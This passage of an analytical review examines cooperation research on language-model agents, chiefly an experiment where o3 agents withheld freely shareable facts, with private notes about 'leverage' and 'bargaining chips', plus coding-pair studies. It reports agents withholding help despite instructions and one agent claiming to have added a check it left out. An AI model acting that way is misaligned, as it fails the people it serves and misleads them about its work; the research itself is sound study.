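Leverage therefore helps an agent when its partner insists on trading. It also requires a fact that the partner can't easily get elsewhere, and each copy that A sends makes the fact easier to get. An agent can use leverage for the good of the group if a swap is the only way to get facts from a reluctant partner. But if every agent follows the instruction, no partner is reluctant and holding out only wastes time. For example, if bargaining adds one round to a job that takes two, an agent completes six jobs in 20 rounds instead of ten. If each agent waits for the other to go first, neither completes any.

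Some of Yadav and colleagues' models wrote privately about leverage and bargaining chips. That alone doesn't show that their strategy was sensible. Whether it was depends on what the other agents would have done if asked without conditions.

Repeated interaction can also encourage sharing. An agent might adopt the rule "I will share with you as long as you share with me", which gives even a selfish partner a reason to share. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, such promises tend to fail. Each player does better by defecting in the last round whatever has happened before, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start. When help is free, however, an agent loses nothing in the last round by sharing with a partner that has shared or by refusing one that hasn't, so the promise and the threat both remain credible.

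### Which goal is the real one?

An agent may also be unsure what it is supposed to achieve. In their prompt, Yadav and colleagues told each agent to maximise the system's overall revenue, then immediately displayed the Revenue Board. An agent could read the board as a team's progress report or as a ranking of competitors. The payoff rule, which credits revenue to whoever submits a task, is consistent with both readings.

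Such doubts can have large effects, as in Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk game. But an agent that mistook its own revenue for the goal would still be indifferent between sharing information and withholding it, at least in a single round. An agent that deliberately withholds information must have concluded that it should beat the others, or that it could get something in return for the information.

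*Team reasoning and cooperation* (Gold, 2014) discusses the economist Ken Binmore's stricter view that a game's payoffs should already include everything that governs a player's choices. On this view, if a player keeps choosing an action that the payoffs rule out, the analyst has written down the wrong game.

The word "utility" in "instruction-utility gap" can mislead, because the revenue credited to a language-model agent may not be what determines its choices. Binmore's approach can't identify the agent's real goal from its choices alone, since an analyst could explain almost any behaviour by inventing suitable payoffs. An experimenter has to change the wording or hide the scores and see whether the behaviour changes.

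### Requests that an agent overlooks

The most ordinary explanation is that the agent wasn't paying attention. Gold separates three steps: noticing a consideration, seeing it as relevant to the choice, and acting on it. A shopper may never read the label that says where an orange was grown, may read it but think its origin irrelevant, or may think it matters and still buy the orange by mistake or through weakness of will. A language-model agent could similarly miss a request in a long message history, read it without connecting it to the group's revenue, or plan to answer it and then leave the action out.

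Free help is especially easy to neglect because ignoring a request doesn't immediately lower an agent's own score. A count of unanswered messages doesn't distinguish missed requests from deliberate refusals, but the agent's other behaviour should differ depending on the cause. An inattentive agent should also miss chances to complete its own tasks, and should answer more often when requests are easier to see. A competitive agent should be most reluctant to help agents close to it or ahead of it in score. An agent seeking leverage should become more helpful when offered something in return.

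### What team reasoning adds

Yadav and colleagues expected that following the instruction and "team reasoning" would be enough to make their agents share. Team reasoning is a theory of how members of a group decide what to do, developed mainly by the economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden. The standard illustration is the Hi-Lo game. Suppose two agents each have time to prepare a file for only one of two jobs, and a job succeeds only if both prepare files for it. The payoffs to the first and second agents are:

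| | Second agent chooses High | Second agent chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| First agent chooses High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| First agent chooses Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both agents want to meet at High, and in experiments almost everyone chooses it. But standard game theory can't explain why, as *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) points out. An agent does best by choosing High only if it expects the other to choose High, and the other's choice depends in turn on what it expects the first to do. If each expects the other to choose Low, both do best by choosing Low.

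Assuming that the other agent is equally likely to choose either job doesn't break the circle. Under that assumption, High gives 1 point on average and Low gives half a point. But if this reasoning were sound, the other agent would follow it too and certainly choose High, so the assumption would be false. Some theories of limited reasoning predict High by supposing that people treat others as choosing at random. These theories may describe how people think, but they don't show that fully rational players would choose High.

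A player who reasons as a member of a team asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?", finds the combination of actions that is best for the group, and does their part in it. In Hi-Lo, the best combination is for both players to choose High. If each knows that they both reason this way, and that the other knows it too, neither needs any other reason to expect the other to choose High.

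An obvious objection is that a preference for the group's payoff would do the same work without this extra machinery. Gold and Colman answer it with a version of the weighing formula. Let a player value an outcome at

λ × own payoff + (1 − λ) × the other's payoff,

where λ is 1 for a complete egoist and 0 for a complete altruist. In Hi-Lo the two payoffs are always equal, so the formula gives the same numbers whatever λ is. Two perfect altruists would face the same problem as two egoists. Caring about the group changes what a player wants, but the player still has to guess what the other will do.

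The objection succeeds in the zero-cost donation game, however. If both players care about the total, each should help, because helping adds 3 to it whatever the other does. A preference for the group's payoff is therefore enough. Team reasoning becomes useful when the value of one agent's help depends on what another does, as with the two files, where an agent that wants the group to do well might still prepare the wrong one.

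Team reasoning can also explain what makes an outcome cooperative. Gold and Sugden (2006) observe in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency* that not every Nash equilibrium is an example of cooperation. When help is free, even mutual refusal is an equilibrium. Gold and Sugden try to distinguish cooperative outcomes by whether people reason as a team, which can't be determined from the payoffs alone.

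Bacharach and Sugden disagree about what a team-minded player should do when others may not be team-minded. For Bacharach, a player who sees the problem as "ours" does whatever is best for the group, allowing for the chance that others see it differently. Let ω be the probability that each of two players thinks this way, and suppose that the rest refuse. In the donation game with free help, the group's total is 6 if both help, 3 if one does and 0 if neither does. If team-minded players help, the expected total is

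6ω² + 3 × 2ω(1 − ω) = 6ω,

compared with 0 if they refuse. They should therefore help however rare they are.

Sugden's more cautious team reasoners cooperate for mutual advantage, and only if they have reason to believe that the others will do their part. When helping is free, they don't risk ending up worse off, but that gives them no reason to believe the others will help. Yadav and colleagues gave every agent the same instruction but didn't tell the agents that the others had received it too. Agents that reasoned as Sugden describes might each wait for the others to share first, even though they all wanted the group to succeed.

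## The zero-cost collaboration experiment

In April 2026, Yadav and colleagues published an experiment in which language-model agents were instructed to help one another and lost nothing by doing so. Two of the eight models tested still completed less than a fifth of the tasks that a simple cooperative routine would have completed. In a lay summary for ICML, a major machine-learning conference, they write that many of the models "refused" to help. The evidence for deliberate refusal is fairly strong for OpenAI's o3 and much weaker for the other models.

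### Ten agents and a hundred facts

Each run placed ten copies of one model in a fictional company called InfoCluse Inc. for 20 rounds. The company had 100 pieces of information, with names such as "Q4 sales data" and "Department 3 budget", and each agent began with a different set of them. Each agent also had two tasks at all times. A task named four pieces, drawn at random from the 100, and an agent could submit it only if it held all four. A valid answer was a fixed phrase followed by the names of the pieces, so the agent didn't have to analyse anything. The program credited $10,000 to the agent for each task it completed and replaced that task with a new one.

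The agents took turns in a new random order each round. On its turn, an agent could ask others for pieces, send pieces, post on a public channel and submit tasks, as many times as it liked. A public directory showed which agents held which pieces. An agent kept its own copy of any piece it sent. The rules offered no reward for being the only holder of a piece, and the information didn't lead to anything scarce, so all three terms in c = s + a + d were zero.

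An agent could also send a piece with a false value. The recipient then earned half as much for a task completed with that piece, while the sender lost nothing.

Yadav and colleagues gave every agent the goal of "maximizing the system's overall revenue" and asked it to cooperate with the others to achieve this. Each round, they also asked each agent to record its "private thoughts", which the other agents could not see. The researchers ran each model five times.

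### What a cooperative group could produce

The paper gives an example of what an agent sees partway through a run. Agent 4's task is to analyse market trends, and it holds two of the four pieces of information required. It still needs "Region 5 market data", which the directory lists under agents 2, 5 and 10, and "Q2 sales data", which four agents hold. In a cooperative group, agent 4 asks the holders for both pieces, and they send copies when their turns come. Agent 4 submits the task in the next round and receives a new one, then starts asking again in the round after that.

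Each task therefore takes two rounds, so an agent can get through its pair of tasks ten times in 20 rounds. For the whole group that makes

10 agents × 2 tasks × 10 cycles = 200 tasks.

Yadav and colleagues wrote a script that always asks for what it needs, sends what others request and submits as soon as it can. It completed 204 tasks on average, four more than the formula gives. Copies gradually spread, so an agent that has collected many pieces sometimes receives a task it can submit without asking anyone. Over 30 rounds the script completed 314 tasks, 14 more than the formula gives.

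The script's output, called the perfect-play ceiling, is better understood as the result of a sensible routine, because the rules allow a higher total. Agents may send pieces that nobody has requested. If every agent sent everything it had to everyone else in the first round, each could submit two tasks in every later round, for a total of 10 × 2 × 19 = 380.

The comparison with the script may also be slightly unfair to the models, because part of the gap between the script and the best models may come from the order of turns. Suppose agent 4 asks agent 2 for a piece after agent 2 has already moved. Agent 2 sees the request in the next round, and if it then moves after agent 4, the task takes a third round. The chance of such a delay is one in four when a task depends on one other agent, and about one in two when it depends on three. Delays become rarer as copies spread and each piece has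 more holders. The script seems to have avoided them, since it completed exactly 100 tasks in a ten-round version, the number expected with no delays.

### Results for eight models

The table gives each model's average output and three other measures. "Requests answered" can exceed 100% because it includes pieces that agents sent without being asked. "Ready tasks submitted" is the share of tasks that an agent submitted once it held all four pieces.

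| Model | Tasks completed | Share of script's output | Requests answered | Ready tasks submitted | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 78.9% | 108.1% | 99.8% | 3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 64.7% | 87.7% | 89.7% | 3.5 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 50.4% | 94.6% | 95.4% | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 45.8% | 52.0% | 89.6% | 10.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 95.1% | 10.6 |
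| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 30.5% | 65.9% | 67.9% | 5.0 |
| o3 | 34.4 | 16.9% | 60.1% | 44.6% | 29.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 5.8% | 77.0% | 11.0% | 24.0 |

The o3 agents exchanged roughly 1,000 messages per run, about twice as many as the Gemini 2.5 Pro agents, but completed about a fifth as many tasks. If they were competing with one another, they earned little by doing so. The average o3 agent earned about $34,000 over the whole run, compared with $161,000 for the average Gemini 2.5 Pro agent.

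GPT-4.1-mini answered most requests but submitted only 11% of the tasks it was ready to submit, which looks more like trouble with the procedure than unwillingness to help. Other experiments have had the same problem. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), only 7.4% of one small model's replies were in a valid format, so its teams' failure did not reflect a choice about cooperating. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) found that a model's measured behaviour can change depending on how strictly the program reads its replies.

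The paper reports inconsistent rates of answered requests. One table gives 94.6% for o3-mini and 65.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while a second table for the same setting gives 70.5% and 48.2%. Both tables show the same number of completed tasks for these models, so that count is the safer measure.

### Is capability related to cooperation?

In "More Capable, Less Cooperative?", Yadav and colleagues tested whether more capable models cooperate less by comparing the number of tasks each model completed with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The correlation was r = 0.16, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The p-value was 0.71, so if capability and output were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would appear 71% of the time.

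They conclude that capability does not predict cooperation. But with only eight models, the test could have missed a substantial relationship in either direction. The standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, and the correlation would have needed to exceed 0.7 to be statistically significant.

The test also measures cooperation by counting completed tasks, but a willing agent may complete few because it is bad at asking for information or submitting answers. GPT-4.1-mini is probably one such agent.

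Two later studies found that more capable models did better at related tasks. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each of two copies of a model half the information needed to solve a puzzle. The pairs did worse than a single copy with all the information, but across 11 models the loss shrank steadily as capability rose. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models in groups of five copies. Models that scored higher when working alone tended to post more messages to the others, though there were clear exceptions, such as Claude Opus 5.5, which posted nothing.

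Both studies make it harder to treat the contrast between o3 and o3-mini as a sign of what happens as models improve, though neither measures quite the same thing as the zero-cost experiment. A pair of agents can lose points on a puzzle because they misunderstand each other, and the agents in Eichhorn and colleagues' experiment had no instruction to help the group.

### Automating one side of the exchange

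A low total can result from agents failing to ask, to answer or to submit. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues ran two more versions of the experiment. In Auto-Request, the system asks the listed holders for every piece that an agent is missing, and the agents decide whether to send it. In Auto-Fulfill, the system answers every request truthfully, and the agents decide what to ask for and when to submit.

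Poor performance in the first version is meant to show that a model is withholding information, and poor performance in the second that it isn't competent at the task. The table shows output as a percentage of the script's.

| Model | Original version | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
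| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was willing to share information but poor at asking for it. Its output nearly tripled when the system made the requests. o3 showed the opposite pattern. It reached 94.9% when the system answered requests on its behalf, so it clearly understood how to request pieces and submit tasks. It reached only 15.2% when other agents depended on its answers.

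The large gap between o3 and o3-mini disappears when the system makes the requests. In the original version, o3 scored 16.9% and o3-mini scored 50.4%. With the system making the requests, they scored 15.2% and 17.2%, a difference well within the variation between runs. By the paper's measure of cooperation, o3, the more capable model, was no less cooperative than o3-mini.

The developer seems to matter more, as it did in Affonso's comparison of 25 models. OpenAI's four models all score lower than the four from Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek when requests are automated. Eight models are too few to be sure, and the experiment doesn't identify what OpenAI's models had in common that might have caused their lower scores.

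### Withholding or overload?

Yadav and colleagues describe o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini as "cooperation-limited". They argue that technical limitations cannot explain why these models scored low when requests were automated, since all three did very well when answers were automated.

That argument has a gap, because when the system answers every request, the agents never have to handle requests from others. The high scores show that these models can ask and submit, but not that they can keep up with incoming messages at the same time. Neither version tests that skill separately from willingness to cooperate.

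Agents may have received many requests. If the 100 pieces are split evenly at the start, each agent holds a tenth of them, so a task requires 3.6 pieces from others on average. With two tasks per agent, each agent would receive about seven requests in the first round. Later, each piece has several holders, and the system asks all of them. In the printed example, agent 4 is missing three pieces, which the directory lists under four, three and two agents. The system would send nine requests, of which at most three need an answer. An agent can ignore a request that another agent has already answered without depriving anyone of information.

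The results for o3-mini fit this explanation better than they fit deliberate withholding. Its output fell by two thirds, from 50.4% to 17.2%, when there were additional requests. If its agents had been willing to answer a certain share of requests, the additional ones should have raised output or left it unchanged.

When requests were automated, the agents also submitted fewer of their completed tasks. The o3-mini agents submitted 95.4% of ready tasks in the original version and 100% when answers were automated, but only 60.7% when requests were automated. GPT-5-mini's rate fell from 95.1% in the original version to 70.5% with automated requests. An agent that fails to submit a task loses its own revenue as well as the group's, so neither rivalry nor bargaining would explain the drop. The agents might well have overlooked finished tasks because a flood of messages distracted them, or because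 they hadn't requested the pieces themselves and weren't watching for them.

Failure to submit explains only part of the fall. Dividing the number of completed tasks by the submission rate suggests that the o3-mini agents had all four pieces for about 108 tasks per run in the original version and about 58 with automated requests. So fewer useful pieces were reaching the agents that needed them.

Overload also can't be a general effect of automating requests, because the other five models apart from o3 all improved. Even GPT-4.1-mini, the weakest performer, went from 5.8% to 30.1%. If overload is the explanation, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini must have been unusually sensitive to it. An experiment could test this by varying the number of requests, or by asking only one holder for each piece and listing unanswered requests at the top of the prompt. Agents that were deliberately withholding information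 should respond much less to these changes than agents that were losing track of requests.

The paper's response rates can't settle the question. They should all be close to 100% in the version where the system answers everything, but they range from 73.4% for DeepSeek-R1 to 114.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The measure evidently includes something besides willingness to answer, perhaps because the environment ignores duplicate transfers.

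### What the agents wrote about their choices

To find out whether agents were withholding on purpose, Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of the private notes for certain words and phrases. They classed a note as "hard defection" if it mentioned withholding, used words such as "leverage" or "bargaining chip", or put the agent's own tasks first. They excluded milder phrases such as "wait for response", which an agent might use innocently.

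By this measure, 39.3% of o3's notes contained hard defection. One o3 agent wrote that a particular piece would be "a great bargaining chip", and o3's notes included 373 expressions of the "leverage" kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had no hard defection. A typical Gemini agent planned to answer two other agents' requests first "to build goodwill".

Yadav and colleagues conclude that the notes confirm that the cooperation-limited models made deliberate choices. They suggest the reverse for o3-mini. The table compares the notes with the number of tasks completed per run, both in the runs that supplied the notes and in the original version.

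| Model | Notes with hard defection | Tasks in the runs analysed | Tasks in the original version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 39.3% | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.1% | 113.6 | 78.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.7% | 156.4 | 93.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.3% | 11.4 | 11.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.1% | 27.2 | 102.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.1% | 43.8 | 62.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 164.8 | 161.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% | 115.0 | 132.0 |

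Only 0.1% of o3-mini's notes contained hard defection, although its agents completed just 27.2 tasks on average in the runs the notes came from. They completed a similar number, 35, when requests were automated. The agents therefore performed very badly while writing almost nothing about withholding or leverage. They could have withheld information without mentioning it, but the notes provide no evidence that they did.

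The last two columns also show that the notes for several models can't have come only from the runs behind the main results. DeepSeek-R1's agents completed 156.4 tasks per run in the runs whose notes were analysed, and 93.5 in the original version. Comparing a model's notes with its main score is therefore risky, except perhaps for o3 and GPT-4.1-mini, whose figures are nearly the same in both columns.

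The pattern for o3 is too strong to dismiss, but the notes are limited evidence of its reasons. A search for "withhold" also finds a note in which an agent writes that there is no reason to withhold anything. Yadav and colleagues describe the notes as reasoning that comes before the agents choose their actions, but the prompt's sample reply puts the actions first, so an agent that followed it would have been explaining decisions it had already written down. Agents could also read their own earlier notes, so a single idea about leverage could recur for many rounds and add to the count each time.

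### Did the agents know that sharing was free?

Yadav and colleagues were struck that o3 and GPT-5-mini wrote about trading in an environment with "no market mechanics or financial framing". Trading terms appeared 27.1 times per 1,000 words in o3's notes and 14.1 times in GPT-5-mini's, compared with 0.9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

But the prompt does have some financial framing. It places the agents in a company, and the Revenue Board gives their earnings in dollars. It also prints a number beside every piece, as in "Q4 sales data (value: 82)". The number is just the content of the piece, which the recipient needs unaltered. A piece with a value of 100 is no more useful for completing a task than one with a value of 54.

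The o3 agent that wanted a bargaining chip seems to have missed this, since it referred to the piece as "Q50 (value 100)". *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) warns that models may interpret an experiment differently than the researchers intend, and o3 may have thought that some pieces were worth more than others.

A second possible misunderstanding, that sending information means losing it, would be more serious. The rules let a sender keep its copy, but the full prompt printed in the paper never states this directly, and it tells agents to use the sending command to "transfer" information. One o3 agent wrote, "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." Taken literally, this means the agent believed it would lose whatever it sent, so sharing did not look free to it.

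An attentive agent could have worked out that it kept what it sent, because its list of holdings would still include the piece afterward. One sentence is also weak evidence about a thousand notes. But the experiment depends on agents knowing that information is non-rivalrous, and a line in the prompt saying "you keep a copy of everything you send" would have removed the doubt.

Some of o3's behaviour is hard to explain by misunderstanding or overload alone. A small bonus for each piece sent nearly tripled its output, so its agents could evidently send many more pieces when they had a reason to. They were probably withholding information on purpose, but it is unclear whether they wanted to beat the others, bargain, or protect pieces they thought they might lose.

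### Longer runs and larger groups

Yadav and colleagues repeated the original version with 10 and 30 rounds, and again with 20 agents. This table gives each model's output as a percentage of the script's output in the same setting, to make the results comparable.

| Model | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 30 rounds | 20 rounds, 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77 | 79 | 83 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66 | 65 | 61 | 51 |
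| o3-mini | 55 | 50 | 49 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76 | 46 | 68 | 20 |
| GPT-5-mini | 66 | 39 | 39 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36 | 31 | 25 | 27 |
| o3 | 15 | 17 | 25 | 18 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 | 7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro leads in every setting, and GPT-4.1-mini is always last. The models in between are less stable. GPT-5-mini completed 65.8 tasks in ten rounds but only 78.7 in 20. Either its agents slowed down sharply halfway through, or they played the longer game differently from the start, since the prompt shows how many rounds there will be. Accumulating messages or a series of failed trades could cause a slowdown. GPT-5-mini answered 100% of requests in the ten-round runs, so a fixed unwillingness to share does not explain its lower rate in the longer runs.

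DeepSeek-R1's dip at 20 rounds is probably due to chance. The paper reports its average in that setting as 93.5 tasks in one table and 84.4 in others, with a margin of error of 31 tasks for the second figure. The paper also gives two averages for GPT-5-mini (78.7 and 75.2, with a margin of 34 for the second), so its slowdown isn't certain either.

The paper mistakenly reports a dramatic collapse between groups of ten and 20 agents in the share of ready tasks that agents submitted, from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini. The figures for ten agents do measure this share, but those for 20 agents are completed tasks divided by 400, the number expected from perfect play. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 73.2%, for example, is 292.6 completed tasks divided by 400. When both group sizes are measured against the script, as in the table above, most models did slightly worse in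 the larger group and only DeepSeek-R1 did much worse.

The response rates for 20 agents also have to be set aside. After rounding, each is 85% of the rate for ten agents. Even the script, which answers every request, drops from 100% to 85%. Nine separate measurements would not all fall by the same proportion, so these figures can't show how the agents' willingness to share changed with group size.

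### Ten copies of the same model

Every agent in the experiment worked only with copies of itself, which could exaggerate a model's tendencies. An agent that asks for something in return before it shares will still get what it needs from agents that share freely, but it may wait a long time among nine others that do the same. One o3 agent in a group of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents might have completed far more tasks than it did among other o3 agents, or its bargaining might have spread to the rest of the group.

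Results from single-model groups are a poor guide to how mixed groups will behave. When Sun and colleagues paired different models, the loss from working together was not midway between the two models' own losses. In Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk game, groups of six Gemini agents always succeeded, but groups with a Qwen agent in place of one Gemini agent failed in most games.

All eight models date from 2025, and their developers have since released several newer generations, so the scores are weak evidence of how models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would behave with the same tasks and directory.

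## When agents are willing to share and still fail

In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1-mini answered most of the requests it received but completed fewer tasks than any other model. An agent that is willing to share may not realise that another agent needs a fact it holds, and the agent that receives the fact may not use it. These failures are easiest to study when a group produces one joint result, because no agent then has a separate score to protect.

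### A choice that no member can get right alone

In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced a kind of group decision called a hidden profile. The facts that all members have point to a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by pooling the facts that each member alone has.

Suppose three people must choose one of three job candidates, and each fact is one point in a candidate's favour:

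| Candidate | Facts that everyone knows | Facts that only one person knows | Facts each person starts with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 0 | 3 (one per person) | 1 | 3 |
| Brown | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Clark | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three people start out preferring Brown, although more facts favour Adams. They all see that Adams is ahead only if each of them shares their private fact. If only two do, those two see a tie between Adams and Brown.

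Even if nobody is secretive, private facts are less likely to come up than shared ones. Suppose three people each hold four facts, one of them private, and each mentions one at random. A fact that everyone knows has a 1 − (3/4)³, or 58%, chance of being mentioned, because any of the three could mention it. A private fact has a 25% chance, and all three private facts come up in only one discussion in 64.

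Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, cite a meta-analysis which found that human groups were much less likely to find the right answer when the facts were split among their members than when every member had all of them.

### Hidden profiles for language models

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks called HiddenBench, which they first released in May 2025. In one task, four agents choose between North Hill, East Town and West City as a place of safety. They all know that West City has well-supplied hotels and lies across a bridge, that East Town has shelter and volunteers and lies beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also has one private fact:

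- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The facts about the river and the dam together rule out the bridge, and the facts about the truck and the fire together rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which still has a driveway. No private fact rules out anything by itself, so an agent can't easily tell that its own fact matters. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

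Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks and adapted five from experiments with people. They also had GPT-4.1 generate 200 more, and kept the 57 that GPT-4.1 agents usually got right when given all the facts and usually got wrong when given only their own share.

Across 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. Groups whose members each had only some of the facts were right 30.1% of the time after discussion. Gemini 2.5 Pro groups did best, at 67.1%, but that was still 31 points below the model's accuracy with all the facts. On the three tasks that the researchers wrote, human groups reached 38.5% after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1 groups reached 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when the model had all the facts.

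To find out whether agents were failing to share facts or failing to use the ones they received, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its facts in the first round. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%, which shows that the agents could use the facts once they had them.

The size of the improvement is less certain, because GPT-4.1's results for the full set work out to about 34%. The 18 tasks were either unusually hard or run under different conditions. But 92.6% is far above both figures.

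Asking agents to be "very cooperative" barely helped, giving GPT-4.1 an accuracy of 24.2% on the three hand-written tasks. Telling the agents that their information might differ raised accuracy to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. The agents seem to have failed less from a lack of goodwill than because they had no reason to think their facts were new to the others. In the weaker groups, agents agreed on East Town before anyone mentioned the private facts. Agents in the stronger groups said things like "Your point about the dam is new to me" and asked for more.

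### Why a better model was not always a better colleague

Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone with all the facts reliably predicted how well groups of that model did. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was 75 points less accurate in a group than alone with all the facts, and no version of GPT-5 did much better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

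Their explanation is that the two situations call for different skills. An agent that has all the facts only has to reason about them. In a group, it must also suspect that others know something it doesn't and ask before everyone agrees, so a model can become much better at reasoning without becoming more likely to ask.

Some models failed in large part because their agents agreed too soon. Groups of four GPT-5 mini agents never solved any of the three hand-written tasks, but their accuracy rose to 27.8% when the researchers told one agent to argue against the others. The same instruction cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%, so it doesn't help every model.

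Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found that pairs of more capable agents lost less from working together. The instructions may account for the difference. Sun and colleagues told their agents that each could see only part of the puzzle, whereas agents in HiddenBench had to work that out. More capable models may be better at exchanging facts once they know that some are missing, but no better at suspecting that facts are missing in the first place. Running HiddenBench's 15 models with a prompt stating that each agent has only some of the facts would test this.

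Sun and colleagues also had a model judge each conversation on four points: whether the agents' claims rested on facts given to either agent, whether either agent asked its partner a specific question, whether an agent combined both sets of facts before answering, and whether the partner checked the answer. Of the four, failure to combine the facts best predicted how much a pair lost. Adding an instruction for each point to the prompt recovered a substantial part of the loss, which suggests that the agents had some of the necessary skills but weren't using them.

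### Two programmers with a free message channel

Agents writing software together have to agree on many more things than agents taking a vote. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. In each task, the two agents had to add different features to the same program, each working on its own copy. They could message each other at any time in ordinary language, and every message appeared in the recipient's next prompt. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and tested both features.

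A pair of agents succeeded only if both features worked, so neither gained by withholding information from the other. Agents lost no points by sending messages, but each message used up one of the 100 actions an agent could take.

Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half as often as a single agent that built both features. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

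The message channel made no significant difference to success. It reduced clashing edits for most models, especially when agents announced a plan at the start, but agents tended to agree on who would edit which lines and not on what the code should do. One pair divided up the lines and still failed because the agents never discussed what values their code should use.

Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed attempts and identified three causes:

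| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations of the partner | 42% | An agent hears exactly what its partner will add and where, then works as if that code won't exist |
| Broken commitments | 32% | An agent promises to add a check, reports that it has done so, and leaves it out |
| Poor communication | 26% | An agent asks which of two approaches its partner prefers and gets no reply |

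These shares amount to 21, 16 and 13 attempts, so another sample could easily put the causes in a different order. Still, the most common problem in this sample arose after the information had arrived. Khatua and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that models learn to distrust claims they can't verify, which is sensible with a stranger but unhelpful with a partner whose copy of the program they can't see.

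### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, November 2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on a similar problem. Two agents each received a request from a different programmer working on the same software. In 50 tasks, the obvious ways to meet the two requests conflicted, although a joint solution existed. In the other 35, the two pieces of code had to fit together, for example by using the same function name. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the final program met both requests.

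| Arrangement | Conflicting requests | Pieces that must fit together |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62 | 86 |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 |
| Two agents, aware of each other but unable to talk | 26 | 60 |
| Two agents that can exchange messages | 20 | 63 |
| The same, with instructions to agree on each change | 22 | 71 |
| The same channel, with each agent shown the other's request | 56 | 83 |
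| Two agents, one after the other | 54 | 77 |

Letting the agents talk helped little. The best version of the channel, which gave each agent an inbox, reached 32% and 77%. Showing each agent the other's request had a much larger effect on the conflicting tasks, so agents that could talk had apparently not learned enough about what the other needed. But in that arrangement the agents were also told to solve both problems together, and in 15% of the conversations one agent did both jobs.

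The agents' messages were mostly sensible. In the conflicting tasks, 88% of conversations dealt with the code in dispute and 59% reached a concrete agreement. But agents left about a third of the messages unread, and they read only 21–23% before starting to edit. Agents here had to check for messages, which they mostly did at the start and end of their work, whereas in CooperBench messages appeared in the recipient's prompt automatically. The unread messages are therefore partly a result of how the channel worked. Even agents that had agreed on a correct design sometimes failed, for instance because each left the merging to the other.

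These results show that a large gap remains in a model released well after the ones in CooperBench. They can't show whether the gap has narrowed, because the tasks differ and Mediratta and colleagues chose theirs to require coordination. *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap when agents built whole programs from a written description. With models that included Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, teams that exchanged free-form messages did worse on average than one agent working alone. In one set of tasks, 26.8% of the text that the teams processed and produced went on exploring what another agent had already explored, and another 22.2% went on redoing work because the pieces didn't fit together.

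### Finding the fact before sharing it

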